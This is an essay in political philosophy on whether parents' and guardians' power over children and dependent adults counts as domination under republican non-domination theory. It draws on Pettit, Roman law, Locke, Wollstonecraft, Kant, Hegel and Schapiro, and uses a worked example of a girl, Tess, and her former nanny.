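# Parental and custodial authority under the non-domination standard

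## What is domination, and why do parents and guardians pose a problem for it?

In political philosophy, republicanism is the theory, unrelated to any political party, that people are free when nobody holds unchecked power over them. Its sources are Roman law and writers such as Machiavelli and James Harrington, and its leading living exponent is the philosopher Philip Pettit. Republicans define freedom as non-domination, the absence of domination. A person is dominated when someone else has arbitrary power to interfere in their choices, even if the other person never uses it.

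Custodial authority is the legal power of a parent or guardian to decide for another person, the ward. The ward is usually a child, but courts also appoint guardians for adults they judge unable to manage their own affairs, for example because of dementia. Wards rarely choose who decides for them and often cannot leave. Republicans should find this alarming, but hardly anyone believes a two-year-old would be better off with nobody in charge. As Gheaus (2021) points out in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination*, republicans have written surprisingly little about custodial authority.

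### The slave of a kindly master

Republicans developed their view in opposition to freedom as non-interference, the idea that people are free to the extent that others leave them alone. Isaiah Berlin gave that idea its best-known modern statement. The standard counterexample is a slave with a kindly master, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry sets out in two steps. The law lets the master whip his slaves whenever he likes, but he is well-meaning and mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is non-interference, his slaves are fairly free, and freer than the slaves of a brutal master. Now suppose that one of them learns to keep on the master's good side and so suffers less and less interference. On the same view, that slave must be getting freer. Republicans reject both results. These slaves are better off than others, but they are still slaves, and the master's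 legal position makes them unfree however good-natured he is.

Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, makes the same point with Berlin's metaphor of a free choice as a set of open doors. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who could shut any of the doors at will but happens not to, so anyone who walks through does so only with his permission.

Critics since William Paley in 1785 have suspected that talk of domination is only a roundabout way of describing how secure people are from interference. A slave whose master is kind enough has almost no chance of being whipped, so these critics find it hard to see what the slave can still complain of. Pettit answers that interference can be made unlikely in more than one way, and that republicans care which way is used. Giving the slave a kinder master makes interference less likely but still leaves the slave with a master. Pettit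 (2026) notes in *Domination and Subordination* that the philosopher Niko Kolodny also objects to having a master, but calls his ideal non-subordination and does not link it closely with freedom.

Pettit's answer is easy to accept in the slave's case, partly because the slave gains nothing from the master's power and would lose nothing worth keeping if it were abolished. A child gains from a parent's power, so the example cannot simply be applied to parents.

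It also matters how strictly one takes the claim that kindness makes no difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) entry, Pettit held in 2012 that only outside checks reduce domination, unless something inside the powerful person disables them as a deep neurosis would. Pettit's 2024 chapter is slightly softer, allowing that one person's ability to interfere with another can vary with "how psychologically congenial they find intrusion". On this view, a mother who could not bring herself to strike her child might dominate the child less. But it makes little difference to ordinary parental decisions about friends, schools and bedtimes, because loving parents make those without any inner resistance.

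### Three conditions and a test

In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, in a definition that Luck (2024) quotes in *Freedom, AI and God*, Pettit gives three conditions for one party to dominate another:

1. The first party has the capacity to interfere.
2. It can do so on an arbitrary basis.
3. The interference would affect certain choices that the other party is in a position to make.

In Pettit's account, interference includes removing an option, replacing it with a worse version by attaching a penalty, and misrepresenting it. A parent who wants to keep a child away from a friend can interfere by locking the door, threatening to stop the child's pocket money, or falsely telling the child that the friend has moved away.

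The third condition matters a good deal for children. On Pettit's account, a person who is not capable of taking an option is not a candidate for freedom in that choice. A newborn cannot choose a school, so no one can dominate the newborn in that choice. Most wards can make some choices but not others, so this condition rules out domination only in the choices they are unable to make.

Pettit's rule of thumb for judging whether people have enough protection is the eyeball test, which people pass if they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Pettit counts only reasons that arise from an imbalance in the power to interfere, so deferring to someone because they know more is not a sign of domination. Because the test depends on reasons rather than feelings, a timid person passes if they have nothing to fear, and defiance doesn't help someone who has good reason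 to be afraid. Most young children with kind parents feel no fear, but that doesn't show that they pass. They have every reason to defer, partly because of what their parents could do.

By this measure, parents hold about as much power as anyone in a modern society. Gheaus notes that the law typically lets them choose a child's home, food, mealtimes, clothes, companions, school, and church, and make most medical decisions. They hold this power at all times and use much of it where nobody else can see. States set some limits, such as compulsory schooling and, in many countries, a ban on corporal punishment. Within those limits, the power is largely discretionary. Whether it is also arbitrary, as the second condition requires, depends on the meaning of "arbitrary", which republicans dispute.

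### What makes power arbitrary

They do agree that arbitrary power need not be random or unpredictable. A slave who has learned to predict his master is no freer for it. Discretionary power is also not always arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the United States Federal Reserve, which has wide discretion but must answer for its decisions by reference to publicly known goals. Power is arbitrary when it lacks a suitable constraint, and there are three main accounts of what that constraint has to be.

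Frank Lovett gives a procedural account of arbitrary power in *What counts as arbitrary power?* and in his books. He holds that power stops being arbitrary when effective rules, procedures or goals reliably constrain it and everyone concerned knows what they are. The rules need not be fair. If a ruling group agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them, Lovett counts this as a reduction in domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that at one stage he was willing to say that the Jim Crow laws of the American South might cease to dominate in a possible world where officials kept strictly to explicit rules, though the laws would still be oppressive. In *The Well-Ordered Republic* (2022), Lovett drops the phrase "arbitrary power" and writes about suitable control instead. According to Effert's review of that book, one sign of such control is that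 other people can ignore the power-holder. For instance, once the law properly protects a married woman's right to work, employers no longer have to consider whether her husband will try to stop her.

In Pettit's later account, whether power is arbitrary depends on whether the people it affects control it. In his 2012 example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can now frustrate her wishes, but he does so on her instructions, so his power over her is not arbitrary. Interfering with people for their own good without such instructions is paternalism. In a passage that Luck quotes, Pettit calls paternalism "an exemplar of domination", because the paternalist acts on a private view of what is good for the other person and sets that person's view aside.

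On the third account, which goes back to Pettit's earlier work, power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to track the interests of the person subject to it. A master who happens to serve his slaves' interests still has arbitrary power, because nothing would stop him if he changed his mind.

Samuel Arnold and John Harris defend this third account in "What is Arbitrary Power?" (2017). Luck quotes a sentence of theirs in which power is arbitrary when no rules or procedures "give A control over B's exercise of that power", which is almost word for word the control account. But Haugaard's editorial for the same journal issue, *Power and meaning* (2017), describes them as laying out all three accounts and siding with the third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says they defend what they call "interest substantivism", and Gheaus classes them the same way. Arnold's *Capitalism,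 Class Conflict, and Domination* argues along similar lines that capitalists hold arbitrary power over workers because the market forces capitalists to use it against workers' interests. The sentence Luck quotes is most likely Arnold and Harris's statement of the position they go on to reject.

Against the control account, as Haugaard relays their argument, Arnold and Harris imagine a racist minority whom an egalitarian majority always outvotes. The racists have no effective control over the laws, yet few people would say that the majority dominates them. Arnold and Harris conclude that the tyranny of a majority is objectionable because such majorities usually ignore the minority's interests, not because the minority lacks control. This argument is reasonable for legislation but weaker for custody. The racists want laws that would injure other people, which may be why their defeat seems harmless,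 whereas much of what parents and guardians decide concerns the ward's own life and injures nobody else. Arnold and Harris were also considering what is good for members of the public as citizens, so extending their account to a single child takes a further step.

### A fourteen-year-old and her former carer

Tess is fourteen, and her father is raising her alone. Irene was her weekday nanny from when Tess was one until she was nine, and the two have spent most Saturdays together since then. Tess loves her. Her father decides this has gone on long enough and tells Irene not to call again. He is a loving and attentive parent, and he thinks Tess should spend her weekends with people her own age. The law where they live lets parents decide whom their children see. He does not have to give anyone a reason, and neither Tess nor Irene can challenge his decision in court.

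The case expands on an example from Gheaus, who regards the power to cut a child off from a former nanny, teacher or neighbour as the worst existing parental right from a republican point of view. It clearly meets the first and third of Pettit's conditions, since Tess's father can take away her phone or tell her that Irene has lost interest, and a fourteen-year-old who can use a bus can choose to visit someone. If his power is also arbitrary, he was already dominating Tess before the spring, throughout the five years of happy Saturdays, because she could spend them with Irene only if he allowed it.

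On Lovett's account, the father's power is arbitrary, because the known rule that parents decide gives him the decision without limiting how he makes it. If a statute instead ordered every parent to end a child's contact with former paid carers at fourteen, and judges enforced it evenly, the father would be carrying out a public rule. His power in the matter would no longer be arbitrary, although Tess would still lose Irene. Haugaard raises a similar objection with arranged marriages. A family that marries off a daughter according to shared and well-known tradition is following rules, but most republicans would still say that it dominates her.

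On the control account the father's power is arbitrary too, even if he means well and is right about Tess's weekends. She never gave him a key to keep. A procedure that gave her own wishes real weight would help, and at fourteen that is easy enough to imagine. But no procedure could put a toddler in control of a parent's decisions, so on this account every parent of a toddler holds arbitrary power over whatever choices a toddler can make, and no reform will change that. Pettit accepts part of this. He has written that caring and uncaring parents alike dominate their children in a state of nature, where there is no law, but he has not built his theory around the problem. He describes a free society as one that gives free status to "at least its adult, able-minded, relatively permanent residents", and Pettit's *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* likewise takes up the state's power over adult,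 able-minded members.

On the interest account, too, the father dominates Tess as things stand, because nothing forces him to serve her interests. If a court could reverse parental decisions that harm a child, he might no longer dominate her. The court's decision would then depend on what it took her interests to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit measured people's interests by what they avow or would be ready to avow. Tess loudly avows an interest in seeing Irene, and a court using that measure would have to give it great weight. Gheaus, who wants an account that also works for infants, replaces avowals with the child's well-being and an interest in growing into someone who can decide. A court applying that standard might side with the father.

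Gheaus adopts the interest account because she thinks the other two do not fit people who lack the moral authority to control how others treat them. This is a persuasive objection to the control account where small children are concerned. It is a weaker objection to Lovett's account, since a rule can protect people who could not have helped make it. The interest account has its own weakness. If a father dominates his daughter whenever he fails to do what is good for her, calling him a dominator adds nothing to calling him a bad father. The reply has to rest on the word "forced", because two fathers may make the same good decisions for the same good reasons when only one of them has to answer to anybody.

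### Four claims that cannot all be true

The difficulty that Tess's case raises is a general one, and it comes from four claims that are each attractive on their own:

1. Uncontrolled power to interfere dominates, however kind its holder.
2. Parents and guardians hold such power.
3. Domination is always impermissible.
4. Some custodial power is permissible.

"Uncontrolled" here means lacking a suitable constraint, and any of the three accounts can specify what counts as suitable. Claim 2 applies to all parents and guardians, so the first two claims imply that all of them dominate their wards. Adding the third makes all custodial power impermissible, which contradicts the fourth. At least one of the claims has to be rejected or revised.

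Claim 1 comes from the example of the kindly master. Eva Kittay and Marilyn Friedman, both feminist philosophers of care, reject it outright. They argue that unequal power over a dependent person is not domination until somebody abuses it or at least tries to. On this view, Tess's father does not dominate her if he has judged well, but the kindly master does not dominate anyone either. Victoria Costa also points out that a wife who escapes her husband's interference by constantly humouring him would no longer count as dominated.

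Other answers keep claim 1 but amend it. People who stress that children are still developing limit the claim to people who can already run their own lives. Those who favour interest-tracking exempt power that is forced to serve the ward's interests, even if the ward has no control over that power.

Anyone who thinks that the public can set and enforce limits on parents would dispute claim 2, because parents who work within such limits do not hold uncontrolled power. Sharing care among several adults would only partly answer claim 2, because each adult would have less uncontrolled power over the child but would still have some.

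Gheaus gives up claim 3 for the power that remains, and treats the domination as objectionable but outweighed by the child's need for care and closeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also treats non-domination as one good among several. Pettit's definition allows this, since he holds that a hindrance can reduce someone's freedom and still be morally right. But on this view, showing that a power is dominating no longer settles whether anyone may hold it. Republicans who want to condemn slavery outright as domination will then need a further reason why nothing could outweigh it in that case.

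Only child liberationists, who would give children much the same rights as adults, are willing to drop claim 4.

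## Why did earlier writers accept a father's power but reject a fatherly ruler?

The republican contrast between free people and slaves comes from Roman law, under which a citizen's son was free but still in another person's power. The main source is *The Digest or Pandects*, a collection of extracts from Roman jurists that the emperor Justinian issued in 533 and S. P. Scott translated into English in 1932. In one extract, the jurist Gaius says that everyone is either free or a slave. In another, he says that everyone is either their own master or under someone else's control, and he places both slaves and the children of Roman citizens in the second group.

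Modern republicans cannot accept the Roman father's power while rejecting a fatherly ruler. Brooks (2024) points out in *Republican Children* that, on their view of freedom, the head of a Roman household dominated everyone else in it. Roman jurists, however, called a man free even while his father held nearly complete legal power over him.

### The father and the tutor

A Roman father kept his power over his children after they grew up. A son could hold public office, or act as guardian to somebody else's child, while still in his father's power. Whatever the son acquired belonged to his father, even if the father had gone insane. Hegel's *Philosophy of Right* describes harsher rules from earlier Roman history. A father could sell his son, and if the buyer set the son free, the son came back under his father's power. The son was free for good only after a third sale and release. Fathers could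 also kill their children, though they later lost that right.

The law may never have let Roman fathers kill their sons at will. Mirković (2015) discusses an ancient text that seems to say the Twelve Tables, Rome's first law code, required a just cause, and modern scholars have collected cases in which the cause was treason. But such a rule protects a son only if someone other than his father judges whether the cause is just.

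Young children whose fathers had died, by contrast, were their own masters in law unless a grandfather had power over them. The jurist Ulpian counts even a small boy in this situation as the "father of a family". Since the boy could not manage his own affairs, he had a tutor. The *Digest* defines the tutor's office as "authority and power over a free person", which the law grants to protect someone too young to protect himself. The office ended when the child reached puberty. Until then, other people could ask a magistrate to remove a tutor they suspected of dishonesty. Afterwards, the former ward could make the tutor produce accounts and could sue him for any losses.

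Nobody could hold a father to account in this way. A six-year-old whose father had died had a guardian who answered to someone, while one whose father was alive did not, though both were equally unable to look after themselves. A forty-year-old magistrate with a living father was still under his power, even though he did not need looking after. Fatherhood itself gave a father his power, whereas a tutor had power because the child was young. Much of what later writers said about parents in effect treats them as tutors.

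### Kings as fathers

Sir Robert Filmer wrote *Patriarcha* around 1640 to attack the idea that people are naturally free to choose their government. He argues that nobody is born free, because everybody is born subject to a parent. In his account, God made Adam lord over his children, who had authority over their own children but stayed under Adam. This lordship passed to Adam's heirs, and present-day kings either are the heirs of the first fathers or should count as such. A king therefore has the same duties as a father on a larger scale, and must feed, clothe, instruct and defend his people.

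Filmer also denies that human laws can limit a king, and again he reasons from the family. A father governs "by no other law than by his own will", and no nation gives children a legal remedy when he governs them unjustly. The law of nature obliges him to do his best for his family, but his children cannot enforce that duty. In republican terms, Filmer's king is a kindly master, because he ought to care for his subjects but no human being can compel him to. Filmer even accepts that a child who inherits a throne has "the right of a father" over grey-haired subjects.

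According to Koganzon's *You're Not the Boss of Me* (2021), several defenders of absolute monarchy modelled the family and the state on each other. The French theorist Jean Bodin proposed giving fathers back the power of life and death, which would teach children early what it meant to submit to an absolute master. John Locke opposed absolute monarchy, but Koganzon stresses that he rejected the parallel rather than using it to demand a freer family to match a freer state. He wanted small children to regard their parents as "their absolute governors", and argued that the state was a different kind of thing.

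### Locke's reply

In his *First Treatise of Government*, Locke ridicules Filmer's idea of fatherhood as a "domineering phantom". In *Of Paternal Power*, the sixth chapter of the *Second Treatise*, Locke argues that parents' power comes from their duty to look after their children until the children can reason for themselves. The power covers only what this duty requires.

For Locke, freedom depends on reason. Free people arrange their own lives within the law and are not "subject to the arbitrary will of another", but they can keep within a law only if they have the reason to know it. A small child is therefore not yet free, and someone else must decide for the child in the meantime: "He that understands for him must will for him too". Brooks mentions that Pettit approvingly quotes Locke's claim that there is no freedom without law. That claim comes from this passage, where Locke explains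 why infants are not free.

If parental power comes from care, it belongs to whoever gives the care, which seriously weakens Filmer's argument. Mothers have as good a claim as fathers, so it is hard to derive the rule of one man from the family. A foster-father has the power too, while a father who stops caring for his children loses it, so nobody could inherit it merely by being Adam's heir. Locke adds that if political power were fatherly power, the king would hold all fatherly power and his subjects would have none over their own children.

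A father's power also ends when his child grows up. English law at the time presumed that people could reason by twenty-one, and Locke says that from then on father and son are as equal as a tutor and his former pupil. Even before that, a father has no power over his child's life or over property the child has earned or received from others. Locke imagines Adam's true heir coming to the throne as a newborn. On Filmer's theory the baby would be an absolute monarch, yet he would still have to obey his mother, nurse and tutors. If he could obey them without losing his crown, other children can obey their parents without losing the freedom they will have as adults.

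Locke admits that fathers often keep a hold over their grown children, because they can leave their estates to whichever child pleases them most. He does not regard this as parental authority, since a Frenchman could get the same hold over an Englishman by promising him a legacy. For a republican, whether the father dominates his son would depend partly on how badly the son needs the land.

He also makes an exception to the end date. In section 60 he says that people who never come to reason well enough to know the law and live within it, whom he calls "lunatics and idiots", are never set free from their parents' government. He quotes the theologian Richard Hooker, who says that the tutors of madmen should "seek and procure their good for them", so the power still has a purpose even though it may never end.

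This exception shows that Locke thinks incapacity is enough to justify parental power. If the power were justified because it is temporary, he could not extend it to someone who will need help for life. Much therefore depends on who judges that an adult is incapable, and Locke provides no procedure for deciding this. For the young he can rely on a fixed age, as the law still does, but modern courts that appoint guardians for adults have to judge each case.

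### Affection as a safeguard

Locke is not much worried that parents will misuse their power, because God, he writes, has given them such tenderness for their children that they seldom err on the side of severity. Mary Wollstonecraft, in *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792), is less sure. She accepts temporary parental authority, and has a reasonable parent tell a child, "It is your interest to obey me till you can judge for yourself". The parent adds that God has implanted affection to guard the child in the meantime. But in the chapter before, Wollstonecraft calls parental affection perhaps the blindest form of self-love. Parents who want their children to get on in the world, she says, use a "most despotic stretch of power" that makes them miserable now for the sake of their future welfare.

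That is a serious objection to Locke's safeguard, because a devoted and ambitious parent has a motive to control everything, while a neglectful one may at least leave the child alone. Wollstonecraft holds that parents who neglect their duty forfeit their right. She also thinks parents should explain their demands, because children can understand the reasons for many of the things they have to do. Hegel rejects giving children reasons because he thinks it leaves them to decide whether the reasons are good, so that everything depends on their whims.

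Wollstonecraft compares parents with kings, as Filmer does, but to discredit both. She objects that kings trace their rights to God and parents trace theirs to Adam, when each should have to show that their authority is reasonable now. She also worries that a child who learns to obey a parent merely for being a parent is ready to submit to anyone. Girls suffer most, she says, because their parents keep them down more than they do boys, which prepares them for "the slavery of marriage". Locke relied on parental authority ending when children grow up, but these girls then passed from their parents' authority to a husband's.

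### Kant and Hegel

Immanuel Kant, in *Theory and Practice* (1793), imagines a government founded on benevolence, like a father's towards his children. It would treat its subjects as too immature to know what was good for them, so they would have to rely on the ruler's judgement about how they ought to be happy, and on his kindness in wanting them to be happy at all. Kant calls this "the greatest conceivable despotism". He argues that people have different ideas of happiness, and that nobody may force another to be happy in a way they have not chosen.

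Kant objects to governing adults as if they were children, but he expects children to obey their parents. He too derives parents' rights from a duty, which they have because they brought a person into the world without that person's consent. They may raise the child until he or she is self-supporting, but they do not own the child.

Kant sees that a guardian's power can create the incapacity that is supposed to justify it. In his essay on enlightenment, he says that benevolent guardians have taken care that most people, including all women, think it dangerous to grow up. This is a gap in the Lockean argument, which requires power to end when the ward becomes capable but leaves the person in power with a good deal of influence over whether and when that happens.

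Modern republicans would still object to Kant's alternative. He allows subjects to use the law against one another but not against the head of state, and he says a people whose laws harm its happiness can only obey. He removes the fatherly purpose from government but leaves the ruler unaccountable, so the ruler can dominate people just as thoroughly even without wishing to make them happy.

Hegel applies the standard to the family itself. He calls the Roman law that let fathers treat their children as slaves one of the blackest marks against Roman legislation. He argues that children are potentially free, so nobody can own them as things. Parents may demand services from them only as part of their education, which must make them able to leave the family. Elsewhere, Hegel notes that Roman fathers did love their children, but he thinks the legal wrong must have greatly weakened that love, which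 Locke expected to restrain parents.

But for Hegel, sons come of age and leave to head new families, while daughters leave to become wives in families that their husbands represent. If he had applied his principle to women, as Wollstonecraft already had, he would have had to condemn this arrangement.

### Is the child undominated, or is the power only justified?

Locke, Wollstonecraft, Kant and Hegel all argue that one person may govern another who cannot yet direct their own life, in order to protect and educate them, but must stop when they can. Ordinary adults can already direct their own lives, so nobody may govern them in this way, however kindly. This defeats Filmer's attempt to derive a king's power from a father's, because it justifies parental power on grounds that do not apply to kings. The argument works without settling whether children are free while their parents govern them.

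A father's freedom does not make his child free, any more than a master's freedom makes his slave free, though Locke sometimes writes as if it did. He says that a child is free by his father's title and understanding until he has his own. His phrase can reasonably mean that the child has the standing of a future free person, so nobody may treat the child as property. This distinguishes the child from a slave by limiting what the parent may do with the power, but it does not address whether anyone can check that power.

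A better defence would be that small children have no will for anyone to dominate. Locke comes close to this when he says that someone without understanding "is not to have any will of his own to follow". This may be right for a newborn, as Pettit's third condition also implies, but it is plainly wrong for an eight-year-old. Hegel says that one purpose of discipline is to break down the child's self-will, which presupposes that the child has a will.

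A father's power ends when his child comes of age, but that also helps less than it seems to. Tess will then be able to see Irene, her former nanny, whatever her father thinks. Until then, he can still decide whether they meet on Saturdays. Similarly, a man who must serve a master for seven years is under that master's power for all seven, even if everyone knows the date of his release.

Still, an end date can check a guardian's power if the ward can then hold him to account. A Roman tutor knew that the child would grow up and could take him to court. The check on parents in Locke is much weaker. He says that grown children always owe their parents honour, but how much depends on how well the parents cared for them. Wollstonecraft similarly thinks that parents who looked after a helpless infant have a right to the same attention in old age. A father who expects to need his daughter later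 has some reason to treat her well now, but she cannot make him answer for a decision while it still matters.

Limits on cruelty are not enough on their own. The emperor Antoninus Pius ordered a governor to hear the complaints of slaves who had fled to the emperor's statue, and to have them sold to someone else if their owner had treated them too harshly. In the same order he insisted that masters' power remain unimpaired. The slaves gained some protection from the worst treatment but were still slaves. Locke's bans on killing children and taking their property are also worth having, but they leave most of a child's life to the parent's discretion, and Tess's father breaks neither of them.

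So the shared argument mainly supports the claim that some custodial power is permissible. To show that this power does not dominate, Locke would have had to make parents accountable as a tutor is, as well as giving them a tutor's purpose. He says that a father who stops caring for his children loses his power over them, but not who decides whether he has stopped. This omission is most serious for the adults in section 60, who may never become able to demand an account for themselves.

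## Does it matter that children are still developing?

Pettit has written little about children, but he does argue that parents may treat them in ways nobody may treat an adult, because children are still growing up. In a passage of *Republicanism* that Brooks quotes, he says that children, "and perhaps some other categories of people", are in a special position. Children need discipline and education if they are to enjoy non-domination as adults, so a republic cannot give them all the opportunities that adults have. Parents and teachers may interfere with them a good deal, provided that this tracks the children's interests. But Pettit also wants children to be "protected as well as anybody else against arbitrary power".

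Pettit can hold both views because non-domination varies in two ways. In *Domination and Subordination*, he describes the Roman ideal of freedom as legally secured independence in a standard range of choices. A person can fall short of it by having fewer of these choices or weaker security in them. Pettit accepts that children will have fewer undominated choices. Brooks takes him to stop short of promising them the same security as adults, but "as well as anybody else" is hard to read that way.

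In *Not Just Deserts* (1990), a book on criminal justice, Pettit and the criminologist John Braithwaite discuss a parent who wants a child to have a sense of independence. They say the parent should adopt a rule of staying out of some decisions, because the child must know that "in a certain domain, however limited, he has more-or-less unconditional sovereignty". This is better than merely letting children have their way more often, since a child who has to ask every time is not independent in anything. But the parent can drop the rule, so by Pettit's later standard, a girl whose father has resolved never to interfere with her reading still reads by his permission.

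In *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit sets children aside. His conception of the citizenry, he says there, does not include them.

### Equal rights for children

Child liberationists deny that children's immaturity entitles adults to govern them. Howard Cohen defended this position in *Equal Rights for Children* (1980), and Schapiro's *Childhood and Personhood* (2003) sets out Cohen's argument before answering it. Cohen agrees that children choose less well than adults, but he points out that adults facing a complicated lawsuit or investment hire an expert and remain free to ignore the advice. He thinks children should have agents who help them in the same way from a very young age. Cohen thinks people with better judgement have no more right to force it on a child than sighted people have to force their help on a blind person.

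Republicans should find this appealing, because an adviser whom the client can ignore does not have a master's power. The usual reply is that equal rights would strip children of protections they are owed. Schapiro notes that an injured adult may refuse life-saving treatment and an illiterate adult may refuse reading lessons, even when refusing is foolish. Children cannot waive their right to care in this way, because if they could, a six-year-old with diabetes could refuse insulin.

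Giving children equal rights would probably also mean holding them equally responsible. In one of Schapiro's examples, a six-year-old draws on her father's desk with a marker pen. He may make her apologise and help clean it, but he does not resent her as he would resent his wife for doing the same. Schapiro suggests that separate courts for young offenders rest on a similar allowance.

Cohen could answer that adults are allowed to ruin their own lives, so the harm from bad choices doesn't justify denying children the same rights. He would have more trouble explaining how a four-year-old would use an agent. She could not choose one or judge his competence, so another adult would have to appoint and supervise him. The agent could also interfere with her choices by misleading her about her options. If she used her new right to leave home, she would still need someone to feed her and would depend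 on whoever took her in. These problems shrink as children get older. A fourteen-year-old can judge an adviser about as well as many adults can.

### A voice of her own

Schapiro argues that adults have authority over children because children cannot yet make choices that are fully their own, whether good or bad. She calls this the attributability argument. She also rejects what she calls the proficiency argument, which rests adult authority on children's bad choices. Plenty of adults choose badly, and she thinks nobody may take over their lives for that reason.

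Schapiro distinguishes producing an action from being its author. A company director who takes responsibility for an employee's blunder is the author of something she did not produce, whereas a child produces actions she is not yet the author of. Schapiro's reason, taken from Kant, is that adults can step back from an impulse, ask whether it gives them a good reason to act, and answer from principles they have made their own. Children are still developing that ability. In an earlier paper, *What is a child?* (1999), quoted in Schroeder's *Treating like a child* (2020), she says that a child cannot speak in her own voice because "there is no voice that counts as hers". PLATO's *What is a child*, a summary of that paper, adds that Schapiro sees play as one way children develop a voice, by trying on different selves.

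Schapiro compares a child, who is not yet herself, to a depressed person, who is no longer herself. Suppose a severely depressed friend decides to quit a job she normally enjoys. Schapiro thinks you might be entitled to stop her, perhaps even by offering her a lift to work and driving her somewhere that usually cheers her up instead. You might be entitled to do this because the illness has taken over, so the decision is not really hers. It would not be enough that quitting is unwise.

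On Schapiro's account, adults still have to earn their authority by protecting children's interests and helping them learn to govern themselves, so a kind but infantilising regime is illegitimate. Adults should also present their demands, as far as possible, as applications of principles that the child could one day adopt.

Even if Schapiro is right, and a father does not wrong his two-year-old by overruling her about bedtime, he may still dominate her. Gheaus's *Republican Families?* quotes Victoria Costa's point that autonomy is a capacity a person has, while non-domination is the absence of a certain relationship with somebody else. A child can therefore be dominated, or protected from domination, before she is autonomous. Similarly, if you alone could decide when the depressed friend counted as depressed, she would have reason to fear you even when she was well.

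Brooks also cites the legal theorist Malcolm Thorburn, who argues that many decisions are not up to children, so parents who make them are not overriding anyone. This is true of a newborn, but for an older child it mostly describes how the law assigns decisions, and a Roman master could have made the same argument about his slave.

Schroeder's main worry is that Schapiro's account applies to too many people. She describes adolescents as being in search of themselves, but so are many people in their twenties and people having a midlife crisis, and nobody may run their lives for them. He prefers to explain parental authority by the parent's relationship with the child. Parents are committed to their children over the long term and help to form the people they become, which strangers do not. This explains why a stranger may not send your daughter to bed. But it will not reassure a republican,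 since a parent who forms a child's character also has a good deal of influence over whether she later approves of how she was raised.

### Tess at four, nine and fourteen

In 1999 Schapiro held that children gain authority over their lives one area, or "domain of discretion", at a time. In 2003 she changed her mind. She now thinks that children's unsettled voice gives adults general authority over them, and that adults then decide which freedoms to allow by asking how well a child would use them.

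The earlier version suits republicans better because it gives a girl who can speak for herself about her friends a claim that her father must respect. On the later version, the freedom is still his to grant, though he has a duty to do it well. Schapiro describes a father who lets his two-year-old choose her pyjamas but would overrule her if she picked thin ones on a cold night. She writes that the child's say in the matter is "doled out to her as if it were a mere privilege".

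Combining Schapiro's earlier view with Braithwaite and Pettit's idea of sovereignty gives a workable rule. A choice belongs to the child once she understands the options and roughly where each would lead. The worse and more lasting the damage a mistake could do, the better she has to understand. Once the choice is hers, her parents may argue with her, but they may not block it, punish her for it, lie to her about it, or take it back merely because they dislike what she chose. They make all other decisions in her interests, after listening to her.

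Gheaus thinks children have an interest in deciding for themselves as far as their present autonomy allows, but she does not settle which choices children should make at which age. The ages that follow are therefore only illustrations, and another child might be ready earlier or later.

Tess is four and spends her weekdays with her nanny, Irene. Tess can decide what to play, which story to hear, and whether to kiss a visiting aunt. Her father decides when she goes to bed, whether she sees a dentist, and whether to keep employing Irene. Tess would be heartbroken if Irene left, and he ought to take that seriously, but she cannot yet compare the arrangements he is choosing between.

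When Irene's job ends, Tess is nine. She knows whom she misses, but she cannot cross town alone or reliably tell whether an adult is safe to be with. So her father arranges the visits and may refuse them if he has evidence that Irene is a danger to Tess. Otherwise, Tess decides whether to stay in touch, and he may not hide Irene's letters or pretend that she never rang. Tess also chooses her own books and her friends at school.

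By fourteen she can take the bus, and she has known Irene for thirteen years. If the visits turn out to be a waste of time, she has lost only some Saturdays, so the choice is hers. Her father may well be right that she should see more people her own age, and he can tell her so, but he may not forbid the visits. He can still move the family to another city or stop her from leaving school. If he found out that Irene was giving her drugs, he could step in, because much more would be at stake.

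Schroeder doubts that competence divides into areas like this. He says his children could choose their own pyjamas at two, but even when they were older they had trouble choosing whenever each was jealous of the colour the other was wearing. He is probably right about the psychology, but adults also buy clothes out of envy without losing the right to choose what they wear. If a parent could reconsider a child's competence whenever the child's motives looked doubtful, the child would have no protected domain.

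### Who decides that she is ready?

So far, the rule describes how a good father would behave but does nothing to stop a bad one, and neither does the fact that Tess is still developing. A strict upbringing might make her an unusually independent woman, but that future benefit would not limit her father's power in the meantime, just as the prospect of her coming of age does not. Pettit's own standard requires more than a future benefit, because he wants children protected against arbitrary power now. Schapiro's demand for principled reasons also applies now, but a parent who justifies every order still gives the orders and chooses the principles. To be secure, Tess needs someone else who can make her father keep out of the choices that are hers.

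He is also usually the one who judges whether she is ready. *Child in the Moral Order* (Schrag, 1977) contains a fable about this kind of promise. A traveller called Garhcs visits the Namuh, among whom one class, the T's, rules another, the D's. He hears that the D's are eventually emancipated, and he notices real affection between the classes. But in two months he sees only one emancipation, and he thinks this D must be a freak because the D looks so much like a T. The names are "Schrag" and "human" spelt backwards, and the T's and D's are evidently adults and children. Schrag expects almost every writer on ethics since Kant to condemn such a society.

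Garhcs needed evidence that the T's could not put off the emancipations. A fixed age of majority provides it, because a father cannot postpone his daughter's eighteenth birthday. But it does not protect the smaller choices that should become hers earlier. Parents can delay those by keeping her unready, as Kant accused guardians of doing. Adam Swift, in *Parents’ Rights, Children’s Religion*, says that in many countries parents who do not want their children to become autonomous can school them at home with almost no regulation. Others use private schools that reinforce the culture of the home so thoroughly that children struggle to get any distance from it.

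Swift sees a risk in good homes as well. He argues that children learn to think for themselves by becoming attached to and identifying with the adults in charge of them, and that this attachment also leads them to adopt those adults' opinions. No rule could remove that influence without harming the child.

The law could still stop parents from benefiting from delay. It could set default ages for particular choices, such as whom to visit, and require a parent who thinks a child is not ready to convince somebody else. A fourteen-year-old advised by one of Cohen's agents could dispute her father's judgement and still have him to look after her. Default ages will be too early for some children and too late for others. Parents who know their child well might judge better, but they could also refuse, and a default age would at least require them to explain the refusal to someone.

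### People who will not become independent

Pettit justifies disciplining children by appeal to the adults they will become. Suppose a nine-year-old has an illness that will kill her before she is twelve. Her parents may still stop her from running into the road, because she would be hurt, but they have little reason left to make her practise long division. Much parental power therefore protects the child as she is now, and her development cannot justify it.

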